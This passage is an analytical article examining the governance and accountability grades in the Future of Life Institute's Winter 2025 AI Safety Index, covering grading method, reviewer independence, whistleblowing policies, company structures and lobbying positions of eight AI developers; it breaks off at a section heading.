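# The governance and accountability grades in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 AI Safety Index

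## What do the governance grades measure, and how were they produced?

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report card on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the third edition, Winter 2025, published on 2 December 2025, a panel of eight outside experts graded eight companies in six domains. The Governance and Accountability domain covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of employees who report dangers. The full report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the grades and the evidence behind them. Anthropic got the best governance grade, a B-, and five of the eight companies got a D+ or a D.

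FLI campaigns on AI policy as well as assessing companies. Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and three others founded it in 2014, according to the EA Forum, and it makes grants, does educational work and lobbies for AI policy at the United Nations, in the United States and in the European Union. TIME reported that 30,000 people signed its 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models. In October 2025, weeks before the grading, it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. The index also has a campaigning purpose, which the two-page summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". How far the grades can be trusted therefore depends a good deal on how they were produced.

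### The companies, the grades and the domain

FLI chose companies mainly by the strength of their models. It took the top ten models on 8 October 2025 from LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes, and from these selected seven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Meta no longer had a model at that level, but FLI kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily in superintelligence research. Alibaba Cloud was the only newcomer, as the previous edition had included DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). No European company was selected. For the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), FLI required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and added the French developer Mistral.

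These are the Winter 2025 governance results, on a scale from 0 to 4.3:

| Company | Governance grade | Governance score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | 2.82 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.54 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | 1.80 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | 1.34 |
| Meta | D | 1.28 |
| xAI | D | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.14 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.08 |

FLI describes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as leading the field in governance, but Google DeepMind's score is closer to Alibaba Cloud's (0.46 lower) than to OpenAI's (0.74 higher).

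FLI groups the facts it collects into indicators, and the governance domain has four. Company Structure and Mandate concerns whether a company's legal form, ownership and duties to shareholders allow it to put safety ahead of short-term profit. A typical piece of evidence is whether the company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The other three indicators deal with whistleblowing. Whistleblowing Policy Transparency covers how much of a company's policy outsiders can read. For Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis, FLI's staff compare the policy with international standards and rate it from 0 to 10. The score is evidence for the reviewers, not a grade. Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record covers how the company has behaved, including past cases, non-disparagement agreements,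 leaks, and departures over safety.

So "governance" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. The Safety Frameworks domain, which has its own indicator for risk governance, covers most of the facts about who is responsible for a company's risk decisions and who can overrule them.

The governance grade also excludes lobbying. FLI records companies' positions on AI laws under the indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations, one of ten in the Information Sharing domain. The report's methodology chapter can make lobbying seem part of the governance grade, because FLI mistakenly printed the description of Information Sharing, which mentions "public and legislative messaging", under the governance heading as well. The sheet that reviewers used for grading has a different description, about whether a company's structure and daily operations "prioritize meaningful accountability"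 for the effects of its AI.

### From evidence to grade

FLI's staff researched the companies, and the outside experts graded them. The staff gathered evidence up to 8 November 2025, mostly from documents the companies had published, and added news reports where journalists had uncovered practices the companies had not disclosed. OAISIS, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to flag risks, helped research the whistleblowing policies.

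FLI also sent each company a voluntary survey of 34 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. It e-mailed the questions on 13 October and asked for answers by 31 October. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai replied, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, so the reviewers had direct answers from only half of the companies on three of the four governance indicators.

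The staff put all of this into grading sheets, one for each domain, that listed the facts about every company under each indicator. They added context, such as the relevant passages of the EU's AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI law. The passage for governance gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy. FLI told the reviewers to treat the Code as a reference point, not a marking scheme.

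The reviewers received the sheets on 10 November and had until 20 November. Each gave a company a single letter for the whole domain, from A+ to F, and could add a short justification. To keep the reviewers roughly in line with one another, FLI described what five of the letters meant for governance:

- An A stands for clear, enforceable accountability at every level, with strong whistleblowing, legal and oversight systems.
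- A B allows minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, as long as roles and accountability measures are definite.
- A C means that basic mechanisms exist but are unclear or inconsistent.
- A D means weak governance, with vague roles and few channels for reporting or oversight.
- An F means no credible framework, or one in name only.

The scale is absolute, so all eight companies could in principle have earned an A. FLI set no weights for the four indicators, which leaves a lot to each reviewer's judgment. A company with a strong legal structure and a secret whistleblowing policy could reasonably get a B from one expert and a C from another. FLI says this freedom lets experts emphasize what they think is most critical, but concedes that it can make the grades less consistent.

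FLI converted the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, down to 0 for an F). If at least three reviewers had graded a domain, it averaged their grades and converted the result back to a letter. The published results are consistent with rounding down to the highest letter whose value the score reaches. For example, OpenAI scored 2.54 and got a C+ (2.3), although its score is closer to a B- (2.7). Meta missed a D+ by 0.02. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, OpenAI would have a B-, and Meta and xAI would each have a D+. A company's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores, so governance counts for one sixth of it.

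FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. Google DeepMind's 1.80, for example, could be the average of three Cs, a C- and a D+, which would be near-consensus, or of two Bs and three Ds, which would be a sharp split.

### How finely the scores separate the companies

Not every reviewer graded every domain, and FLI does not say how many graded governance. Judging by the published scores, the number was probably five, assuming that the same reviewers graded all eight companies. Each letter grade has a value with one decimal place, so an average over five reviewers must be a multiple of 0.02, and all eight governance scores are. With three, four, six or seven reviewers, at least one of the published scores would be impossible. Eight would work only under a rule that rounds some exact halves up and others down.

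If the count of five reviewers is right, one reviewer lowering a grade from D+ to D, a step of 0.3 points, would lower a company's score by 0.06. If one reviewer had marked Alibaba Cloud one step lower, its score would have fallen from 1.34 to 1.28, the same as Meta's, and both companies would have received a D. The five lowest scores are all within 0.26 points of one another, so the order of those companies shouldn't be taken as a finding about them.

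Higher up the table, the differences depend less on any one reviewer's grade. A single reviewer would have had to change a grade by 3.7 points, the distance from an A- to an F, to erase OpenAI's lead of 0.74 over Google DeepMind. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is smaller, at 0.28, but closing it would still take a change of 1.4 points by one reviewer, or about one grade step by each of the five.

### What the reviewers could not see

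The evidence is mostly information that companies chose to publish. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. This is a serious problem for the governance grades, because systems for reporting concerns are internal. When FLI's staff rated whistleblowing policies, they gave zero on every item for which they found no information. That is defensible if FLI wants to discourage secrecy, but it means the governance grade partly measures disclosure.

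FLI replies that it picked indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and that it used the survey to fill gaps in the public record. But a company that answers the survey can earn credit for a policy that outsiders cannot read, and FLI cannot check the answer. FLI says that it must assume official reports are truthful and calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), itself a scorecard, reviews a range of similar exercises and concludes that the lack of transparency about companies' internal practices limits all of them.

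FLI also accepts that a focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. For DeepSeek and Z.ai, FLI says under Reporting Culture only that it found no public trace of whistleblower cases, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks. A reviewer cannot tell from this whether employees had nothing to report or had no safe way to report problems.

American and British developers tend to publish voluntary policies, while Chinese developers work under state rules and have less reason to. In Winter 2025 FLI added notes on Chinese regulation to every domain so that reviewers would not judge the three Chinese companies by Western habits of disclosure. The notes made a difference in some domains, where reviewers gave credit for rules such as China's binding requirements on labelling AI-generated content. For governance, FLI wrote only one sentence, which was that China has no regulatory framework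 for protecting whistleblowers. That may help explain why the companies publish so little on the subject, but it gave reviewers nothing to credit in place of the missing policies.

Direct published criticism of FLI's method is hard to find. The most useful comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators in its own Safety Frameworks domain. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria with fixed weights. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations and reasoning, so that others could check their judgments. They say they chose depth over the breadth of evaluations such as FLI's, and they admit that their scoring is subjective too. But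 a company that disputes a SaferAI score can find the exact judgment it disagrees with, whereas for a governance grade FLI provides the evidence, an average and a short summary of reviewers' comments.

### The independence of the panel

FLI says it selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Five are professors at North American universities: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Stuart Russell. Jessica Newman directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The eighth, Sneha Revanur, founded and heads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

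Revanur's place on the panel is the hardest to reconcile with FLI's description. FLI had funded Encode. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025), a grant page, lists a recommended $250,000 in general support. Encode was also in open conflict with OpenAI, one of the companies under review. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Encode had criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional business and helped to draft SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency and whistleblower protection at frontier AI developers. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

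In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that Calvin accused the company of intimidation on 10 October, a month before the grading began. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that Encode's funding and its support for Musk raised legitimate questions. Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode. FLI was also a party to the dispute, as one of at least seven nonprofits that reported subpoenas from OpenAI, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came*.

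The dispute is directly relevant to the governance domain because OpenAI's restructuring is the main new evidence about the company under Company Structure and Mandate. FLI's biography of Revanur mentions neither the grant nor the subpoenas.

None of this shows that anyone marked OpenAI unfairly. The company came second of eight in governance, and one reviewer called its final structure "far better than expected". FLI does not say whether Revanur graded this domain. If she did, and if there were five graders, a mark one full letter too harsh would have lowered OpenAI's score by 0.2 points. Without that reduction, its score would be 2.74, which is a B- instead of a C+ but still second place. Keeping grades confidential may protect reviewers from pressure by the companies, a real concern given that one of them has been sending subpoenas. It also prevents anyone from testing whether a reviewer's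 outside commitments affected a score.

FLI's own campaigning is more visible in the Information Sharing domain than in the governance domain. One Information Sharing indicator records whether a company endorsed FLI's superintelligence statement, and another records whether it answered FLI's survey. The governance domain includes neither indicator, although the survey answers supplied much of the evidence on whistleblowing.

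## Why did each company get its grade?

Anthropic and OpenAI got the best governance grades, and they were the only two of the eight companies with a legal structure meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Google DeepMind had the highest score for its whistleblowing policy but still got only a C-. The Future of Life Institute published very few of the reviewers' comments on this domain, so outsiders can't tell how much each fact counted. The appendices to its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) do include the evidence the reviewers read. That evidence explains the order of the top three companies fairly well, but it explains the order of the other five poorly.

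### Company structure

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors are therefore allowed to hold back a profitable product because it seems dangerous. But benefit status alone does not require them to, and in most companies the shareholders choose the directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, as Anthropic passes certain dates and funding milestones. Its main weakness is that shareholders can change the arrangement if a large enough majority agrees. The required majority rises as the Trust gains power, but FLI doesn't say how high, so it is hard to judge whether the Trust could withstand determined investors. The Future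 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists the structure as unchanged.

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, shortly before FLI stopped collecting evidence. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary, which capped what investors and employees could earn and owed the rest to the nonprofit. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the subsidiary. Critics objected, some in an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

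Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The business has become a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, which must advance OpenAI's mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders. A Foundation committee oversees safety and security across the whole organization. One reviewer called this "not optimal" but "far better than expected", presumably comparing it with the December 2024 plan.

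OpenAI's recapitalization benefited investors by replacing their capped returns with ordinary shares. FLI's sheet omits this change, and its recap of the previous edition still describes the cap in the present tense. The OpenAI Foundation holds shares worth about $130 billion and will get more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. It therefore has a large financial interest in the business it has to restrain, whereas Anthropic's trustees have none. That may be one reason OpenAI's grade was lower, although no reviewer is on record as saying so. FLI reported no further change to the structure in 2026.

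xAI went the other way. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit and became a benefit corporation a month later, with the purpose of making "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it quietly dropped that status. In November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, it nevertheless described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, and it did so again as late as May 2025. The episode reflects badly on xAI's candour as well as its structure. In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX confirmed that it had acquired xAI, in an all-stock deal that valued it at roughly $250 billion.

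For Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entries on structure contain little more than the words "for-profit company". FLI argues that this structure may legally require managers to put shareholders' returns first. That is somewhat overstated for the American companies, because courts there give directors wide discretion, and a board that delayed a risky model could usually defend the delay as good for the company in the long run. But nobody at these companies has a special duty to insist on such a delay. Since the five entries are nearly identical, the reviewers had only the evidence on whistleblowing as a reason to grade Google DeepMind higher than the other four.

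### The whistleblowing policies

FLI's staff rated each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, scoring each item from 0 to 10. They took most of the items from three international standards: ISO 37002 (a guide to running whistleblowing systems), the International Chamber of Commerce's guidelines, and the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive. They added some items specific to AI, such as protection for employees who report that the company has broken its own safety framework.

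The 29 items fall into five categories: reporting channels (eight items), whistleblower protection (seven), investigations (five), governance of the system (five) and AI safety (four). The policy-quality score is the average of the five category averages. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) scores next to a plain average of all 29 items, which FLI does not publish.

| Company | Policy-quality score | Plain average of 29 items (own calculation) | Governance grade |
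|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.1 | C- |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.2 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.0 | B- |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2.7 | D |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.3 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.6 | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | D |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | D |

The top three companies' grades run in the opposite order to their scores. Their policies are so close in quality that the reviewers had little reason to separate them on this indicator, so structure and track record likely determined the order of their grades. Google DeepMind has neither a protective structure nor a clean record, and its policy probably raised its grade above the D's.

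Google's first place also depends on how FLI averages the scores. Items in small categories count for more than items in large ones, so each AI safety item is worth a twentieth of the final score and each item on reporting channels only a fortieth. OpenAI collected 151 points in total, Google 147 and Anthropic 144, so a plain average puts OpenAI first and Google second, with Anthropic still third. Neither method is clearly better. FLI's method keeps the eight items on reporting channels from outweighing the four on AI safety, but it also makes each AI safety item very influential.

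Every company scored zero on eight of the items:

- watching for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation
- protecting the staff who receive and investigate reports
- confirming receipt of a report within seven days
- letting the whistleblower appeal against the outcome
- measuring how well the system works
- setting rules for keeping and deleting records
- training employees and investigators
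- having an outside body certify the system

Most of these items concern what happens after someone has made a report. A company can score well for offering an anonymous hotline and firmly promising not to retaliate, without committing to do anything with the information it receives. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because FLI's survey had no question about five of the eight items (monitoring, measurement, records, training and certification). A company with a private policy could earn points on those only by volunteering the details. The survey did not cover any item in the category on governance of the system, which makes up a fifth of the score. Only Meta earned points in that category, with 5 out of 10 for secure documentation.

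### Checking the scores against the survey

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains the companies' full answers, some of which do not match what FLI's staff wrote in the grading sheet.

According to the sheet, the survey showed that Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. But Google had chosen the answer "public", linked to its code of conduct and added that it has several internal policies on whistleblowing. The sheet therefore presents FLI's judgment as Google's own answer. The judgment itself is defensible, because a code that leaves the details to internal documents is not a full policy. In the previous edition, FLI's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had classed Google as "fragments public" on similar evidence.

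A more serious discrepancy concerns deadlines. Google chose the strongest of six survey options, reporting that it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90, and that whistleblowers may go to its leadership or to outside parties such as regulators if it misses a deadline. FLI gave Google 0 for acknowledgment within seven days and 2 for feedback within three months. It did not explain these scores, though it noted elsewhere in the same sheet that Google had described its "investigation timeframes". FLI accepted unverified survey answers on other items, so doubt about Google's truthfulness is very unlikely to explain the scores. With full marks for both deadlines, Google's score would have been 5.6.

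FLI made an error in OpenAI's favour, or at least read its survey answer generously. It gave OpenAI 10 for protecting employees who go to the media when other channels have failed. OpenAI said in the survey that it fully protects disclosure to external parties, but in its note on that answer it mentioned only government agencies that enforce laws. It also said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure. With a zero on this item, OpenAI would have scored 4.5 and fallen to third.

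OpenAI also deserved its low mark on whether its policy covers reports that the company misled regulators, evaluators or the public about AI capabilities. Google and Anthropic said their policies cover such reports, and each got 8 points. OpenAI left that option unticked and got 0. With those 8 points, it would have scored 5.2, ahead of Google's published 4.9. OpenAI listed only current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation, while the other two included former employees. That gap is notable because former staff have been among OpenAI's best-known critics.

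The sheet's text is more favorable to xAI than its scores are. The text credits xAI with having described protections against retaliation, but xAI said in the survey that its policy names no specific form of retaliation as prohibited and sets out no penalties, procedures or remedies for it. FLI's staff gave xAI zero on that item, which is consistent with its survey answers.

The reviewers received the survey answers along with the sheets, so they could have noticed all this. The order of the top three on policy quality means very little, because changing one or two marks is enough to rearrange it.

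### Silence and the Chinese companies

FLI gives zero for missing information because leaving those items out of the average would let a company raise its score by publishing only its best rules. But this can lower a score substantially. Meta, which did not answer the survey, got its 2.2 from public documents alone. When it answered for the 2026 edition, its score rose to 4.7. Some of that rise may reflect real change, since Meta was by then drafting new reporting rules for AI risks, but much of it probably comes from Meta disclosing more.

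The rule hurt the Chinese companies most. DeepSeek has published no policy and did not answer the survey, so it scored zero on all 29 items. Z.ai returned the survey but chose "prefer not to answer" rather than "no policy" for the whistleblowing section, so it is unclear whether the company has a policy. Alibaba Cloud's 0.5 comes from Alibaba's code of ethics, which FLI found in a 2014 filing with the US securities regulator. In the code, Alibaba promises that employees who report violations will not suffer retaliation, and names a compliance officer to receive reports. Alibaba's small lead over the other two may therefore come more from its New York stock market listing than from anything it does about AI.

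FLI told the reviewers that China has no system of rules to protect whistleblowers, particularly on AI safety, and repeated this in 2026. The claim is right about AI but too broad, because China protects whistleblowers in some fields even though it has no general whistleblower law. Its Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers or cut their pay for reporting workplace safety problems. Under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, anyone may report violations to the authorities, who must keep the person's details confidential and protect their lawful rights.

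On paper, then, Chinese law would give some protection to a DeepSeek employee who reported a data breach to the authorities, but probably not to one who reported that a model had dangerous capabilities or that managers had suppressed a safety test. American employees were not much better off when the reviewers were grading, because the whistleblower protections in SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. A fuller note on Chinese law would have been fairer, but it would not have changed the companies' scores, which measure their own policies. Nor would it have helped to rank the three Chinese companies, since the same laws apply to all of them.

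### How companies have treated people who spoke up

The last indicator, on reporting culture, covers companies' conduct, and FLI suggested a demanding standard for it to the reviewers. A good company would have an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff say they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. It would also promise not to enforce old non-disclosure agreements on safety matters. FLI cites no such survey for any of the eight companies. Its evidence consists mainly of incidents that reached the press or the courts.

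Meta has the most troubling recent record. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir critical of the company, and Meta obtained an order barring her from disparaging it. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta says she signed the non-disparagement agreement voluntarily. The case was ongoing when FLI published its 2026 edition. Earlier, the US National Labor Relations Board had ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal.

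The new case at Google is weaker evidence. A former Google Cloud director sued in November 2025, alleging that a supervisor had blacklisted him for reporting the supervisor's misconduct, including drunkenness at work. He also claimed anti-white bias, which FLI doesn't mention, though the Bloomberg Law report it cites put that claim in the headline. The suit has no apparent connection with AI safety or Google DeepMind, and its claims are only allegations. In 2026 FLI listed another retaliation claim against Google, by a sales employee in London, and noted that a judge had dismissed it. Google's older record is more relevant. FLI's summary describes repeated conflicts with employees who raised ethical or scientific objections, several of whom lost their jobs.

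In July 2025, xAI employees leaked documents about "Project Skippy". The company had asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train its Grok models to recognize emotions, and the consent forms gave xAI perpetual rights to the recordings. FLI calls this a "semi-whistleblower" leak, and xAI had not responded publicly by November. The leak suggests that some staff trusted journalists more than xAI's internal channels, though it is not a case of retaliation.

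The Alibaba case is the clearest and oldest example of retaliation. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. FLI says the company had ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba fired the manager, but later also fired the employee, accusing her of spreading false information, and dismissed ten colleagues who had publicized the case. FLI advised reviewers to give evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older cases. This weighting may help explain why Alibaba Cloud finished just above Meta with a weaker policy and the same kind of legal structure, although the gap is too small to need much explanation.

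Only the disputes at OpenAI were mainly about the safety of AI. Several employees had resigned over safety, and departing staff had risked losing their equity if they criticized the company. In June 2024 the "Right to Warn" campaign called for stronger protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI said in the survey that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses unless they bind both sides. FLI found no new incidents in the months before the Winter 2025 edition, but the older ones still fell within the 24-month period.

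Anthropic's record was clean, and FLI also had some positive evidence. In July 2024, the company publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. FLI also listed Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, because the law protects whistleblowers. The governance sheet includes no other positions on legislation, because FLI records companies' lobbying under Information Sharing.

DeepSeek and Z.ai also have empty records, but theirs are much less informative. Google, Meta and Alibaba employ far more people and have existed far longer, so they would have more disputes even if they treated their staff equally well. A dispute must also become public before FLI can find it, which is less likely where employees have little legal protection and the press is not free.

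The reviewers may nonetheless have given some credit for the absence of scandal. On FLI's scale, an F means no credible accountability framework. That fairly describes what the sheet contains for DeepSeek and Z.ai, yet both companies got a D. In comments from the 2026 edition, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in empty entries, while others looking at the same entries pointed out that there were no reported incidents of retaliation either.

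## How did lobbying count?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted lobbying towards a company's Information Sharing grade, and so towards the overall grade, but not as an indicator in the governance domain. The other nine Information Sharing indicators include whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its models, reports serious incidents and speaks openly about extreme risks. FLI's executive summary, however, listed Anthropic's support for state laws among the company's "governance commitments".

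These are the Winter 2025 results for Information Sharing:

| Company | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | 3.74 |
| OpenAI | B | 3.00 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.28 |
| xAI | C | 2.20 |
| Z.ai | C- | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek | C- | 1.74 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | 1.54 |
| Meta | D- | 0.85 |

The grading scale directly rewards support for regulation. To earn an A, a company must advocate stronger safety standards in public and before legislatures, disclose a lot, and cooperate with outside evaluators. A company can show some self-interest and still earn a B if it supports most safety initiatives. A C means mixed or neutral positions, a D means messaging that plays down risks or discourages oversight, and an F means messaging that actively undermines safety regulation or misleads the public.

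A reviewer who weighted all ten indicators equally would have made lobbying one sixtieth of the overall grade, but some reviewers probably gave it more weight. FLI attributes Meta's D- to its "aggressive lobbying" and its leaders' dismissal of existential risk. Averaging only the other five domains would have put Meta fourth overall instead of sixth.

OpenAI got a B, the grade for companies that support most safety initiatives, even though FLI says that opposing SB 1047 and supporting federal preemption lowered the company's score. FLI recorded no law that OpenAI supported. OpenAI's detailed public rules for how its models should behave, and its report to the G7 on its safety practices, presumably compensated for this.

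### The recorded positions

FLI tracked the American companies' positions on four laws or bills and on federal preemption, a national rule that would override state AI laws:

- The EU AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.
- SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
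- SB 53, its narrower successor, became law in September 2025. As Goldman describes it, developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents to the state, and share their assessments of catastrophic risk.
- The RAISE Act is New York's bill on safety plans and incident reporting at frontier developers.

| Company | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
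|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None recorded | Cautious support | Endorsed | None recorded | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | No public stance | None recorded | Supported |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed "high-risk" label for general-purpose models | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade group opposed | Called for federal leadership |
| Meta | Lobbied to weaken it | Opposed | No public stance | Trade groups opposed | Supported |
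| xAI | No public stance | CEO supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance |

Both positions that FLI lists for Google, on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, came from groups linked to the company rather than from Google itself. On SB 53, FLI cites only TechNet, an industry group that represents Google. TechNet called the bill too broad and warned that its disclosure rules could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. On the RAISE Act, FLI cites an unnamed group "with ties to Google". However, FLI states in its results chapter that Google itself opposed or lobbied against SB 53. FLI similarly writes that Meta opposed the RAISE Act "through" Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA).

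A trade group's position is weaker evidence than a company's own, because the group speaks for many members and some may disagree. It is still evidence, because companies pay for these groups, which can fight a bill without any member having to defend the fight in public, and FLI records no objection from Google or Meta to what the groups did for them.

The entry for OpenAI on SB 53 is too favorable. While the bill was under negotiation, OpenAI wrote to Newsom's office asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a US federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's Code of Practice. Encode's Nathan Calvin argues that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonizing it with other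 standards. FLI quotes the letter under preemption but lists "No public stance" under SB 53, so a reviewer who read only the SB 53 entry would have missed OpenAI's attempt to change the bill.

FLI may have been slightly unfair to Anthropic. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that it would rather see frontier safety handled at the federal level than by "a patchwork of state regulations". FLI calls this a departure from the company's earlier opposition to preemption, but a company can prefer a federal law and still object to blocking state laws before one exists.

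### The Chinese companies

Reviewers could say little about DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud based on this legislation, so FLI looked at their part in writing Chinese standards. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. The standard covers training data, models and safety assessment, but not frontier risks. Alibaba helped draft the binding standard that requires AI services to label the content they generate. FLI lists no such work for Z.ai.

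Reviewers commended DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud for this work, but it is difficult to compare with a position on SB 1047. Helping to draft a standard does not show whether a company argued for stricter or looser rules, and FLI does not report what either company proposed. Chinese developers also have little opportunity to campaign publicly against government measures, so their silence is a poor guide to their views.

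### Does opposing a bill show poor accountability?

A company can have good reasons to oppose a safety bill. OpenAI argued that SB 1047's requirements, including third-party evaluations and incident reporting, would slow innovation and put American firms at a disadvantage. Google said that state oversight could fragment regulation. Meta called the bill's safety requirements overly broad. People with no stake in these companies shared some of these doubts. Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. Google had similarly argued that the EU AI Act should target applications instead of the underlying models.

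FLI's scale makes little allowance for such reasons. A developer that backed well-drafted laws and fought badly drafted ones could look "mixed", which is how the scale describes a C. Companies also sometimes support regulation out of self-interest. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argues that some large companies exaggerate existential risks to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors, a view FLI records in its 2026 edition. Anthropic could benefit from rules it already largely follows.

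FLI bases its case for the indicator on patterns across several laws, where the case is much stronger. By November 2025 FLI had found no binding AI safety law that OpenAI, Google or Meta had supported. Each company had resisted parts of the EU's rules, opposed California's first bill and called for federal leadership or preemption when no comparable federal law existed. Any one of those objections may be reasonable, but together they would have left the companies with almost no binding safety duties.

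SB 53 was a good test of the companies' sincerity because it dropped much of what they had disliked in SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Anthropic, which also had concerns about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53. OpenAI sought a way to comply through other frameworks, and Google's trade group opposed the bill.

Companies' own statements strengthen FLI's case. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged US senators to require federal licences and external audits for AI. The next year OpenAI opposed third-party evaluations in SB 1047, and in 2025 Altman told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Altman may have changed his mind for good reasons, but a reader who relied on the 2023 testimony would have misjudged what OpenAI would accept.

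Opposition to a single bill is weak evidence about a company's accountability. A long record of opposing binding rules while praising regulation in general is fair evidence about its public messaging, so it makes sense to count that record under Information Sharing. It would fit badly in the governance domain as FLI defines it, because a company could lobby against SB 53 and still protect its whistleblowers well.

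The indicator on FLI's call for a ban on superintelligence, in the same domain, is harder to defend because FLI is rewarding agreement with its own campaign. A developer can take extreme risks seriously and still think a ban unwise. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign the call. FLI also counted six staff signatures at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI. Reviewers acknowledged Zhang's signature, which may have helped Z.ai get the best Information Sharing grade among the Chinese companies.

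### What FLI left out

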